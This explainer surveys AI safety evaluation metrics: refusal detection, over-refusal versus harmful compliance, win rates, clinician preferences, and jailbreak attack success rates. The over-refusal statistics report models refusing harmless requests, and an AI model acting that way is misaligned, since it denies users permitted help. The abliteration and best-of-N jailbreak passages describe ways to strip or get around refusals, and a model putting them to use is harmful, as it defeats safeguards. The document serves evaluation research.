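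In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built a criterion that doesn't require a judge. They edited a model's stored knowledge to produce two versions, one in which the singer Rihanna is a researcher and another in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is faithful to that version and unfaithful to the other. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, which random scoring would do half the time.

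None of the seven metrics tested beat chance on every model and task. The filler tokens metric identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for a Qwen model on fact-checking questions, but only 28% of the time for a Gemma model on the same task. These figures use a version of the metric that measures how much the answer's score changes. The yes-or-no version was correct less than 1% of the time for the Qwen model, mainly because it often gives both explanations the same score and a tie counts as a failure. The usual 50% baseline is therefore misleading for yes-or-no metrics.

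The edits did not always work either. A successfully edited model should assign a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other version's. The models nearly always did so on fact-checking questions, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between countries and cities. A low score on that task could mean that either the metric or the edit failed.

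## What refusal rates count and what they miss

A *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. Researchers use it to measure safety on harmful requests and overcaution on harmless ones. It records only whether the model declined, whereas a win rate compares two answers and an attack success rate counts harmful answers. To compute a refusal rate, researchers must decide how to detect a refusal, whether a partial answer counts as one, and which requests a model ought to refuse.

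### Detecting a refusal

The method of counting refusals that takes the least computation is *phrase matching*, in which software searches each answer for wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The alternative is a judge that reads the whole answer. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report results from both for ALIGNBEAM, their method for making an unsafe model safer. It mixes in a safer model's token probabilities at the start of each answer. They count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases. Their judge decides whether the answer shows the harmful behaviour that the prompt requested. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 687 harmful requests.

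| | Refused (phrase matching) | Not harmful (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ALIGNBEAM | 16.9% | 51.7% |
| With ALIGNBEAM | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Gain | 73.9 points | 45.0 points |

Incoherent text explains much of the gap in the first row. This version of Llama has no training as an assistant, and it sometimes rambles or repeats itself in response to harmful requests. The judge correctly marks such text as harmless, although the model has not refused. With ALIGNBEAM, the main problem is polite refusals that use words not on the list. When Chawla and colleagues used a different safer model, phrase matching gave a figure more than 80 points below the judge's.

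The ALIGNBEAM paper calls phrase matching the conservative choice because it usually gives lower rates, but phrase matching shows a larger improvement than counting harmless answers, 73.9 points compared with 45.0. Both figures can be right. ALIGNBEAM made the model refuse far more often, but about half of the original answers were already harmless, so there were fewer harmful answers to prevent. A developer who cares about harm should quote the smaller gain.

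Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. Some models apologise and then give the harmful answer. DeepSeek-Math-7B did this when ALIGNBEAM influenced only the first six tokens, so the researchers extended this to the first 20. The list of matched phrases also includes the word "harmful", so a helpful answer about cleaning products that warns of harmful fumes would count as a refusal.

Phrase matching works better when models refuse in similar wording. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models and identified 94 refusals. Phrase matching missed 41 of these, which implies a refusal rate of about 28% instead of 47%. A GPT-4o judge labelled 94.0% of the answers correctly, and phrase matching 77.5%. The gap was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of answers and a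 trained classifier on 96.3%. On a narrow text-completion task in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a keyword rule flagged no compliant answers as refusals in a sample of 504 and missed few refusals.

Judges make mistakes too, often by labeling answers as refusals when people do not. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges caught all 20 refusals in a sample of 50 answers but also flagged five answers that human raters had considered non-refusals, each by two to one.

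Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found a larger error in *The Alignment Veto*, which asked 26 models survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa. Human raters checked 500 answers that a small judge model had labelled as refusals, and 27.2% of them contained an answer. A typical one disclaims knowledge of the data and then estimates "3" on the survey's scale. The study's main measure was how much more often a model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Correcting the labels reduced the average difference only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but for one model, FANAR-1.9B, it fell from 20.5 to 1.9. A judge's errors may barely change an average over many models but still produce a false finding about one of them.

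### Answers that partly comply

A model can also answer part of a request or a safer version of it, and benchmarks score such responses differently. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), the FalseReject benchmark counts a safe partial answer to a harmless request as a success, while XSTest counts a partial refusal of such a request as an error.

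Counting partial refusals can erase most of a method's advantage. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares a safety method of that name with ordinary fine-tuning, using harmless requests that look dangerous. The new method's model refused 30.1% of them outright and partly refused another 9.7%. The fine-tuned model refused 39.9% outright and partly refused 1.0%. The new method leads by about 10 points if only outright refusals count, but by about 1 point (39.8% to 40.9%) if partial refusals are included.

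A judge model's instructions can determine whether an answer counts as a refusal, and readers may not notice. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave one judge model two sets of instructions. The lenient version accepted vague alternatives as compliance, while the strict version required the answer to do what the user had asked. On answers to harmless requests, the judge's agreement with human raters (Cohen's kappa) was 0.48 with the lenient version and 0.81 with the strict one. However, the raters were also following the strict definition, so the result shows that the judge can apply that definition, but not that it is the right one for other studies.

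Even a "strict" refusal rate can be ambiguous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent 141 biology requests to 19 models, five times each. Three judges sorted the answers into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (deflecting, or answering a different or narrower question), direct refusal, and non-responsive. In different places, the paper defines strict refusal as direct plus non-responsive, direct plus indirect, or all three. Under these definitions, GPT-5.4 Mini's strict refusal rate on the highest-risk requests is 31.0%, 42.1% and 45.9%, respectively.

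In a side experiment by Weidener and colleagues, changing the definition of refusal reversed the measured effect of an instruction. They tested DeepSeek R1 with no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and with one that told it to refuse when in doubt. The instruction raised the refusal rate from 15.0% to 31.1% if non-responsive answers did not count as refusals, but lowered it from 93.3% to 77.2% if they did. The increase is more credible because one judge had been labelling long, substantive answers as non-responsive.

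Models that rarely refuse can also differ in how fully they comply, which a single refusal rate doesn't show. On the highest-risk requests, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B had strict refusal rates of 0.0% and 0.4%. But Llama complied fully with 98.3% of them, while R1 complied fully with only 59.1% and partly with another 36.2%. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study refused fewer than half of these requests and partly complied with at least 10%.

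Partial compliance does not necessarily make a model safer. The judges attributed only 32.4% of these nine models' partial answers to safety concerns. Some partial answers may contain a complete procedure with a disclaimer, and others may contain only harmless background. Weidener and colleagues did not measure how much help the answers provide, and left that to a later study.

### Refusing the right requests

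A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests and is useless. Researchers therefore separate two kinds of error:

- *Over-refusal rate*: the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses. For example, Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program.
- *Harmful compliance rate*: the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. This is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate on those requests, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by correcting a false premise.

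*Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing, combines two refusal rates:

J = refusal rate on requests that the model should refuse − refusal rate on legitimate requests.

A model that refuses exactly the right requests scores 1. One that refuses legitimate requests as often as those it should refuse scores 0, and one that refuses legitimate requests more often scores below 0.

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests. Model A refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 80 of the legitimate ones, while model B refuses 80 of the harmful requests and 5 of the legitimate ones. A looks safer by overall refusal rate, at 87.5% against B's 42.5%, but B scores higher on J, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on legitimate ones. A's J is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and B's is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

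The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If 90% of the requests were harmful, B's refusal rate would rise to 72.5% with no change in its behaviour, and its J would still be 0.75.

### RefusalBench

RefusalBench contains 141 requests in 47 groups of three. Each group presents the same task at low, intermediate and high biological risk. Weidener and colleagues calculated J by subtracting the refusal rate on low-risk requests from the rate on high-risk ones. Overall strict refusal rates in May 2026 ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

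| Model | Overall refusal rate | Rank by refusal rate | Low-risk requests refused | High-risk requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 1 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 2 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 3 (tied) | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 7 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 19 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

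Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused most often and barely distinguished between risk levels. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, the refusal rate rose by 16 points while J fell by 65%. Opus 4.5 already refused every high-risk request, so Opus 4.7 could only add refusals at lower risk levels.

These rates describe the whole service that users reach, which may include separate filters as well as the model. RefusalBench counts an answer blocked by a provider's filter as a refusal, and Weidener and colleagues think this filtering may explain much of Anthropic's high rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, excluded blocked answers from its analysis.

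Using J to choose the best model also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that high-risk and low-risk requests are equally common. Out of 100 requests of each kind, Grok would fail to refuse about 18 high-risk ones and refuse 3 low-risk ones. Opus 4.5 would refuse every high-risk request and about 33 low-risk ones. Opus 4.5 is the better choice if a missed high-risk request is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If users send 100 low-risk requests for every high-risk one, that threshold rises to about 160.

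### Whether the risk levels are a fair standard

Weidener and colleagues assigned the risk levels by fixed rules, based on public databases and official classifications of each request's biological subject. They froze the requests before testing any model, so the results could not influence the levels. Keeping the task constant also makes it harder for a model to score well by reacting to the type of task.

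But a subject's official classification does not show whether a particular answer would be dangerous. The high-risk requests have a legitimate research purpose, so a developer could reasonably want a model to answer some of them, yet J counts every such answer as a failure. J also excludes the intermediate level, where Grok refused 54.0% of requests and Opus 4.5 refused 91.9%. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only independent experts could determine which of those refusals were justified.

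They also wrote 15 requests with no legitimate purpose, which any well-aligned model should refuse. When these replace the high-risk requests in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, and it moves from eighth place to second. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064, and Grok remains first.

The 15 requests are a fairer standard of what a model should refuse, but they are easier to tell apart from the legitimate requests because their wording also differs. Gemini could have scored low on the original version because it missed the risk, or because it detected a legitimate purpose and answered for that reason. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so a low J is stronger evidence of a problem when it comes from refusing low-risk requests, as with Kimi, than from answering high-risk ones.

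### A larger audit of both errors

In another study from May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, using 7.1 million responses to four sets of prompts. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032). On the OR-Bench test set, all four combinations of high and low rates occurred:

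| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance is about −0.02 with Airavata included and about −0.38 without it. Their conclusion that a model's over-refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its harmful compliance is therefore too strong, because it depends heavily on that one model. The other models show some sign of a trade-off, though the evidence is weak with so few models. Qwen's results still show that a model can keep both rates low.

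The over-refusal rate also depends on which legitimate requests a test contains. Llama-3-8B's rate ranged from 2.8% on prompts based on Wikipedia to 17.1% on a test set about demographic groups.

Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models to label every response. The over-refusal rates based on the two sets of labels were almost perfectly correlated across models and test sets (r = 0.990), but the harmful compliance rates were much less correlated (r = 0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on one test set, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The labels differed mostly on answers that gave indirect help or included disclaimers.

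### The case for a plain refusal rate

In a check of 150 answers from RefusalBench, phrase matching agreed with the three judges 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that phrase matching had missed. This agreement is a good reason to report refusal rates. It is usually easier to determine whether a model declined than whether its answer was harmful, and readers can understand the result without knowing how a judge defines harm.

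The exact definition of refusal may also matter little for an overall ranking. In RefusalBench, counting partial compliance as refusal raises the overall refusal rate from 30% to 46%, but Weidener and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between the model rankings under the two definitions. The definition matters more for the high-risk requests alone, where the correlation is about 0.90 and DeepSeek R1 moves from last place to 11th.

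Phrase matching is also cheap. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* rejected GPT-4o as a judge because labeling about 20,000 answers would have cost too much. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal partly because other researchers can reproduce the result. A fixed list of phrases always gives the same text the same label, whereas a company can update or withdraw a judge model.

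But a fixed list does not guarantee comparable results over time, because models change how they refuse. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 began one refusal with "I'm not going to help with this", which contains none of the 22 phrases on the ALIGNBEAM list. If a list misses more refusals in newer models, the measured refusal rate will fall even if the models refuse just as often.

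Training can cause the same problem within a single experiment. Kim and Kim trained models to explain why a request was dangerous without stating that they were refusing. This reduced over-refusal and kept compliance with harmful requests low, but searching for apologies and "I cannot" phrases would miss many of the remaining refusals. Researchers can check for this by hand-labelling a small sample of answers from each model they compare. Li and colleagues labelled each answer by whether it delivered what the user had requested, regardless of whether it announced a refusal. This method identifies both polite refusals that lack a standard phrase and harmful answers that begin with an apology.

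## Win rates compared with refusal rates and safety ratings

A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers a model does give. To compare quality, researchers show a person or a judge model two models' answers to the same request and ask which is better. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which the rater prefers its answer, usually with a tie counting as half a win.

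A win rate depends on the opponent, so researchers who compare many models often convert the results into *Bradley–Terry scores*. These are chosen so that, as closely as possible,

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example with three models. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B to C 70% of the time (2.33 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 77.8% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank two models that nobody has compared directly. But real preferences need not follow the formula, because raters may prefer A to B for one reason and B to C for another.

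Both measures are relative. If two answers are equally dangerous, one of them can still win.

### How a refusal scores in a comparison

People rarely vote for a refusal. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, and only 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current data, won 16%. Normal answers won 36%. This is probably below half because users can also declare a tie.

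These votes don't show that the refusals were wrong, since a person who asks for something dangerous may well vote for the model that provides it. Ethical refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that judge models reward refusals more than human users do, and called the difference "moderation bias". The judge's instructions can also determine in advance whether a refusal is favoured. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the judge is instructed to look for a clear, brief and polite refusal of dangerous requests and to penalise usable harmful detail. In a study of harmless requests, discussed below, the judge is instructed to prefer whichever answer provides more of what the user asked for.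 Each instruction suits its own kind of request, but neither suits every request in a benchmark that mixes dangerous and harmless ones.

Suppose two models answer equally well, but model A refuses 10% of requests and model B refuses none. If raters prefer a refusal to an answer 4% of the time, A's win rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 4% = 45.4%. If a judge prefers the refusal 90% of the time, A's win rate is 54%. The raters and the judge rank the models in opposite order, and neither win rate measures whether A refused the right requests.

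### Clinicians' votes and their safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared preference with safety in medical answers. It analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who voted without knowing which models had written the answers. Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 meant that the answer could mislead or was dangerous, and counted as a failure.

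| Model | Preference rank (of 12) | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

By these scores, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS-120B to Llama 3.3 70B about 79% of the time, although GPT-OSS-120B failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. But the second and third most preferred models had two of the three lowest failure rates. Elhassan and colleagues contrast GPT-OSS-120B with "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 7.2% of the time and which clinicians liked almost as much.

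The evidence across all 12 models is weak. One of the paper's figures gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the scores and failure rates in its main table give about −0.06. It is also unclear whether the −0.64 was calculated from preference scores, which would mean that preferred models failed less often and contradict the paper's argument, or from rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred, which would mean that they failed more often. The table's near-zero correlation supports a more modest conclusion, that preference did not predict safety across these models. Even that depends heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, because without it the correlation is about −0.4, with preferred models failing less often.

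The models also faced different cases, so their failure rates are not directly comparable. Clinicians in each specialty chose which models to test, and some cases were far harder than others. On heart tracings, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. Neither GPT-OSS-120B nor Llama 3.3 70B received cases with images, but their cases may still have differed in specialty or length. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to rank models by how dangerous they are.

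A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing two answers to the same case, rated by the same clinician. Clinicians rated the answer they chose as safer than the rejected one in 54% of the 5,168 comparisons, equally safe in 42%, and less safe in 4%. When the two harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time.

That agreement is much closer than the paper's title suggests. Some of it may be a halo effect, in which a clinician who likes an answer rates it higher on everything. The larger problem is the 42% of votes where the ratings were equal. Both answers could be safe or both could be dangerous, and the vote would be the same, so a developer can't use votes alone to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, even with many more of them.

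### What the clinicians rewarded

Elhassan and colleagues also examined which features of the answers predicted the votes. They fitted a separate statistical model for each of three groups of features and measured how well each model fit with a *pseudo-R²*, which is 0 if the features don't help predict the vote and approaches 1 if they predict it perfectly.

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Share of the three groups' total |
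|---|---|---|
| Surface: length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% |
| Safety: accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 | 48.3% |
| Behaviour: refusing, referring the patient to urgent care | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| All features together | 0.731 | – |

The paper concludes that surface features outweigh safety, but the two groups overlap heavily in explaining the vote. Their shares add up to 1.139, while all the features together reach only 0.731. Adding the other features to the surface group raises the fit by 0.143, and adding them to the safety group raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either group. Completeness is also doubtful as a surface feature in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning sign is less safe.

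Refusals were rare in these data, so they could not explain many votes, however strongly clinicians felt about them. The tiny share for behaviour therefore does not show that clinicians are indifferent to refusals.

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed each vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the Bradley–Terry scores, which changed the rank of several models. This correction can reverse at most about 6% of votes in the comparisons with complete ratings, and it doesn't address cases where both answers are dangerous. Reporting failure rates next to the preference ranking, which they also recommend, is more informative.

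### Quality losses that refusal rates miss

In another study from August 2026, pairwise comparison detected a difference that refusal rates mostly missed. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether safety training makes answers less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared four open-weight models with versions that had undergone *abliteration*. This procedure removes a model's tendency to refuse, without further training, by finding a direction in its activations associated with refusing and removing that direction from the weights.

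Both versions answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The judge, GPT-5-mini, compared each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Yoon and colleagues define *safety cost* as the win rate of the version without refusals, so a higher value means the safety-trained version did worse.

On the OR-Bench requests, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a safety cost of 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean. The safety-trained version refused 1 of the 100 English requests and 6 of the 100 Korean ones, while the other version refused none. Even if the judge counted all six Korean refusals as clear losses, they would account for only 6 of the 33 points, so at least 27 points came from requests that both versions answered. A refusal rate does not measure differences between those answers.

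When both versions answered, the judge's reasons mostly concerned how usable and complete the answers were. In one example, both gave correct instructions for testing security cameras, and the judge slightly preferred the list with more checks. Refusals mattered more on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains requests that models are more likely to mistake for dangerous ones. Gemma's safety cost on that benchmark rose from 24.0% in English to 54.0% in Vietnamese. The gap between the two versions' refusal rates rose from 22 to 53 points, so refusal rates would have been enough to detect the problem.

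The paper's claim that the penalty is consistently larger for speakers of other languages is too broad. Averaged over the five languages and three sets of requests, the penalty was 19.3 points larger than in English for Gemma 3 and 10.9 points larger for Qwen2.5. The difference was only 0.6 points for Llama 3.3, and for Qwen3 the penalty was 10.3 points smaller than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to weaker safety training outside English.

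Most of the "costs" are also below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version. In Korean, Gemma's safety-trained version still won 67% of the OR-Bench comparisons, against 92.5% in English. "Cost" here therefore means a smaller advantage than in English. That advantage may exist because abliteration damages a model's general abilities. If abliteration did more damage in English than in other languages, it could produce the same pattern without any effect of safety training.

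Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation with ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous. The gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. Damage from abliteration may explain some of Gemma's gap, but most of the gap appears only when a request sounds dangerous. They also trained a smaller Qwen3 model with and without safety data, and again found a smaller loss outside English. This supports the method, but only for Qwen3, the model family in which the gap is reversed.

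Win rates can hide refusals too. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, Gemma's safety-trained version refused 15 of 100 requests in English and still had a win rate of 79%. A developer who saw only the refusal rate on OR-Bench would miss most of the loss in Korean. In the clinical study, the votes could not show how often both answers were unsafe. These metrics measure different things, so a good result on one is little reassurance about the others.

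### Correcting a win rate for length

People and judge models both tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they asked it to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

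Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length:

1. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds of a win as the sum of three terms, for the model, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the request.
2. Set the length term to zero.
3. Convert the result back into a probability for each request, and average.

For example, if the model and request terms add up to 0.2 and the length term is 0.6, the predicted chance of winning is 69%, compared with 55% without the length term.

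After correction, the same GPT-4 model scored 41.9% with concise answers and 51.6% with detailed ones. The correction also moved an older GPT-4 model, whose answers were about half as long as the opponent's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

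The correction helped some models less than others. For the older GPT-4 model, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Dubois and colleagues instead report the variation relative to each model's average score, which fell from 25% to 10%, partly because the correction raised many of the averages.

A longer answer can also contain more useful information, so correcting for length may remove some of a real advantage. When Yoon and colleagues recalculated their results using only pairs of similar length, the gap between English and other languages fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. The reduction could reflect the judge's bias towards length or a real difference in useful information. Reporting both figures shows how much of the result depends on which explanation is right.

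### Winning without ranking answers correctly

Developers also train models on preferences, and here too the metric affects whether the training appears to work. The training data are pairs of answers in which a person or model has marked one as better. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the trained model gives the answer marked as better a higher probability than the other.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) found that most of the preference-trained models it tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40%, or 53% after an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, and the better answer is often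 longer.

One reason for the low scores is that training can reduce its loss without changing which answer in a pair the model ranks higher. Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards a model for making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one than it was before training. Suppose a model starts out giving the worse answer 100 times the probability of the better one, and training reduces this to 10 times. With a common setting (β = 0.1), the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but the model still ranks the worse answer higher. In their experiments, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the model began to overfit.

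They also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training a small model, Pythia 2.8B. Both rose at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A developer using ranking accuracy to choose a version of the model would therefore pick a later one than a developer using win rate.

A high win rate can be real even when a model's ranking accuracy is low, because ranking accuracy concerns fixed answers that the model might never write, while a win rate concerns the answers it does write. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Zhang and Ranganath, who both worked on that paper, later proved that if preference data is the only evidence, a form of win rate is the only metric that both scores better-liked answers higher and weights each answer by how often the model produces it. Ranking accuracy does not weight answers this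 way.

Their proof still lets researchers use any metric that applies an increasing function to each preference probability and then averages the results. Suppose model X has a 60% chance of beating the opponent on every request, while model Y has a 99% chance on half the requests and a 15% chance on the rest. X has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57%, but Y has the higher average log-odds, 1.43 against 0.41. Researchers also have to choose the requests and the opponent.

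### When preference is the right metric

When the question is which model people would choose, a win rate measures the outcome of interest directly. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to model how refusal policies affect companies' market shares. Market share depends on which model people choose, so an expert's opinion of whether they chose well is irrelevant for this purpose. Similarly, a company can best learn whether its refusals annoy customers by asking them.

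The argument is weaker when researchers use a win rate as evidence of safety. Users may not notice a plausible but wrong drug dose, and an answer the user liked may harm other people. Zhang and Ranganath's proof does not support this use, because it applies only to evaluation from preference data alone, and safety is additional information.

Expert ratings can supply some of that information. A second judge model may miss the same errors as the first, but a clinician's rating comes from outside the models and can reveal those errors. Because the clinicians voted on the same answers they rated, Elhassan and colleagues could also check what the votes left out. Yoon and colleagues similarly asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to compare about 100 pairs. When neither the speaker nor the judge declared a tie, they chose the same answer 88–93% of the time.

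Expert ratings can also be wrong. In the clinical study, clinicians agreed moderately on harmlessness and less on accuracy, and nobody followed patients to see whether an answer rated harmful would have hurt them. If several clinicians rate the same answers, researchers can at least measure their disagreement and report it with the failure rate.

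## How attack success rates depend on the judge and the number of attempts

Refusal rates and win rates mostly come from asking a model for something directly. Developers also need to know how a model responds to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. Researchers measure how well a jailbreak method works by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer. They use it to rank attacks and to compare the safety of models.

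### The formula and its arithmetic

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the rate so that both the judge and the number of attempts are visible. Let *J*(*q*, *y*) be 1 if judge *J* accepts *y* as a harmful answer to request *q*, and 0 if not. If the attack gets at most *K* answers to each of *n* requests, then

attack success rate = (number of requests with *J*(*q*, *y*) = 1 for at least one answer) ÷ *n*.

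The rate counts requests rather than answers, so one accepted answer out of 100 makes the whole request a success.

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. As with false positives across several metrics, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that all *K* attempts fail:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400, although no single attempt is more effective. A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, 50 attempts per request will produce a reported success rate of 39.5% even when every answer is harmless.

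In practice *p* differs between requests, so its average isn't enough to predict the attack success rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time. If it always does so on 20 requests out of 100 and never on the other 80, the success rate is 20% however many attempts the attack gets. If every request instead has a 20% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, the success rate after five attempts is 67%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets *p* vary between requests according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1).

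### When two rates can be compared

In January 2026, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

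Chouldechova and colleagues give a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues as an example of a failure of coherence. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an existing one on the same Llama 2 model. The new method sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the existing method sampled only one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison cannot show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

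An attacker can try 392 times, so a many-attempt success rate is a reasonable metric, but a fair comparison gives the other method and the plain request the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. That study compared them with a baseline of one attempt per plain request, which scored 31%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent benefit of these attacks may come from asking repeatedly.

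Validity can fail even when the number of attempts is equal. If a judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, a model whose true rate is α will on average have a measured rate of

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

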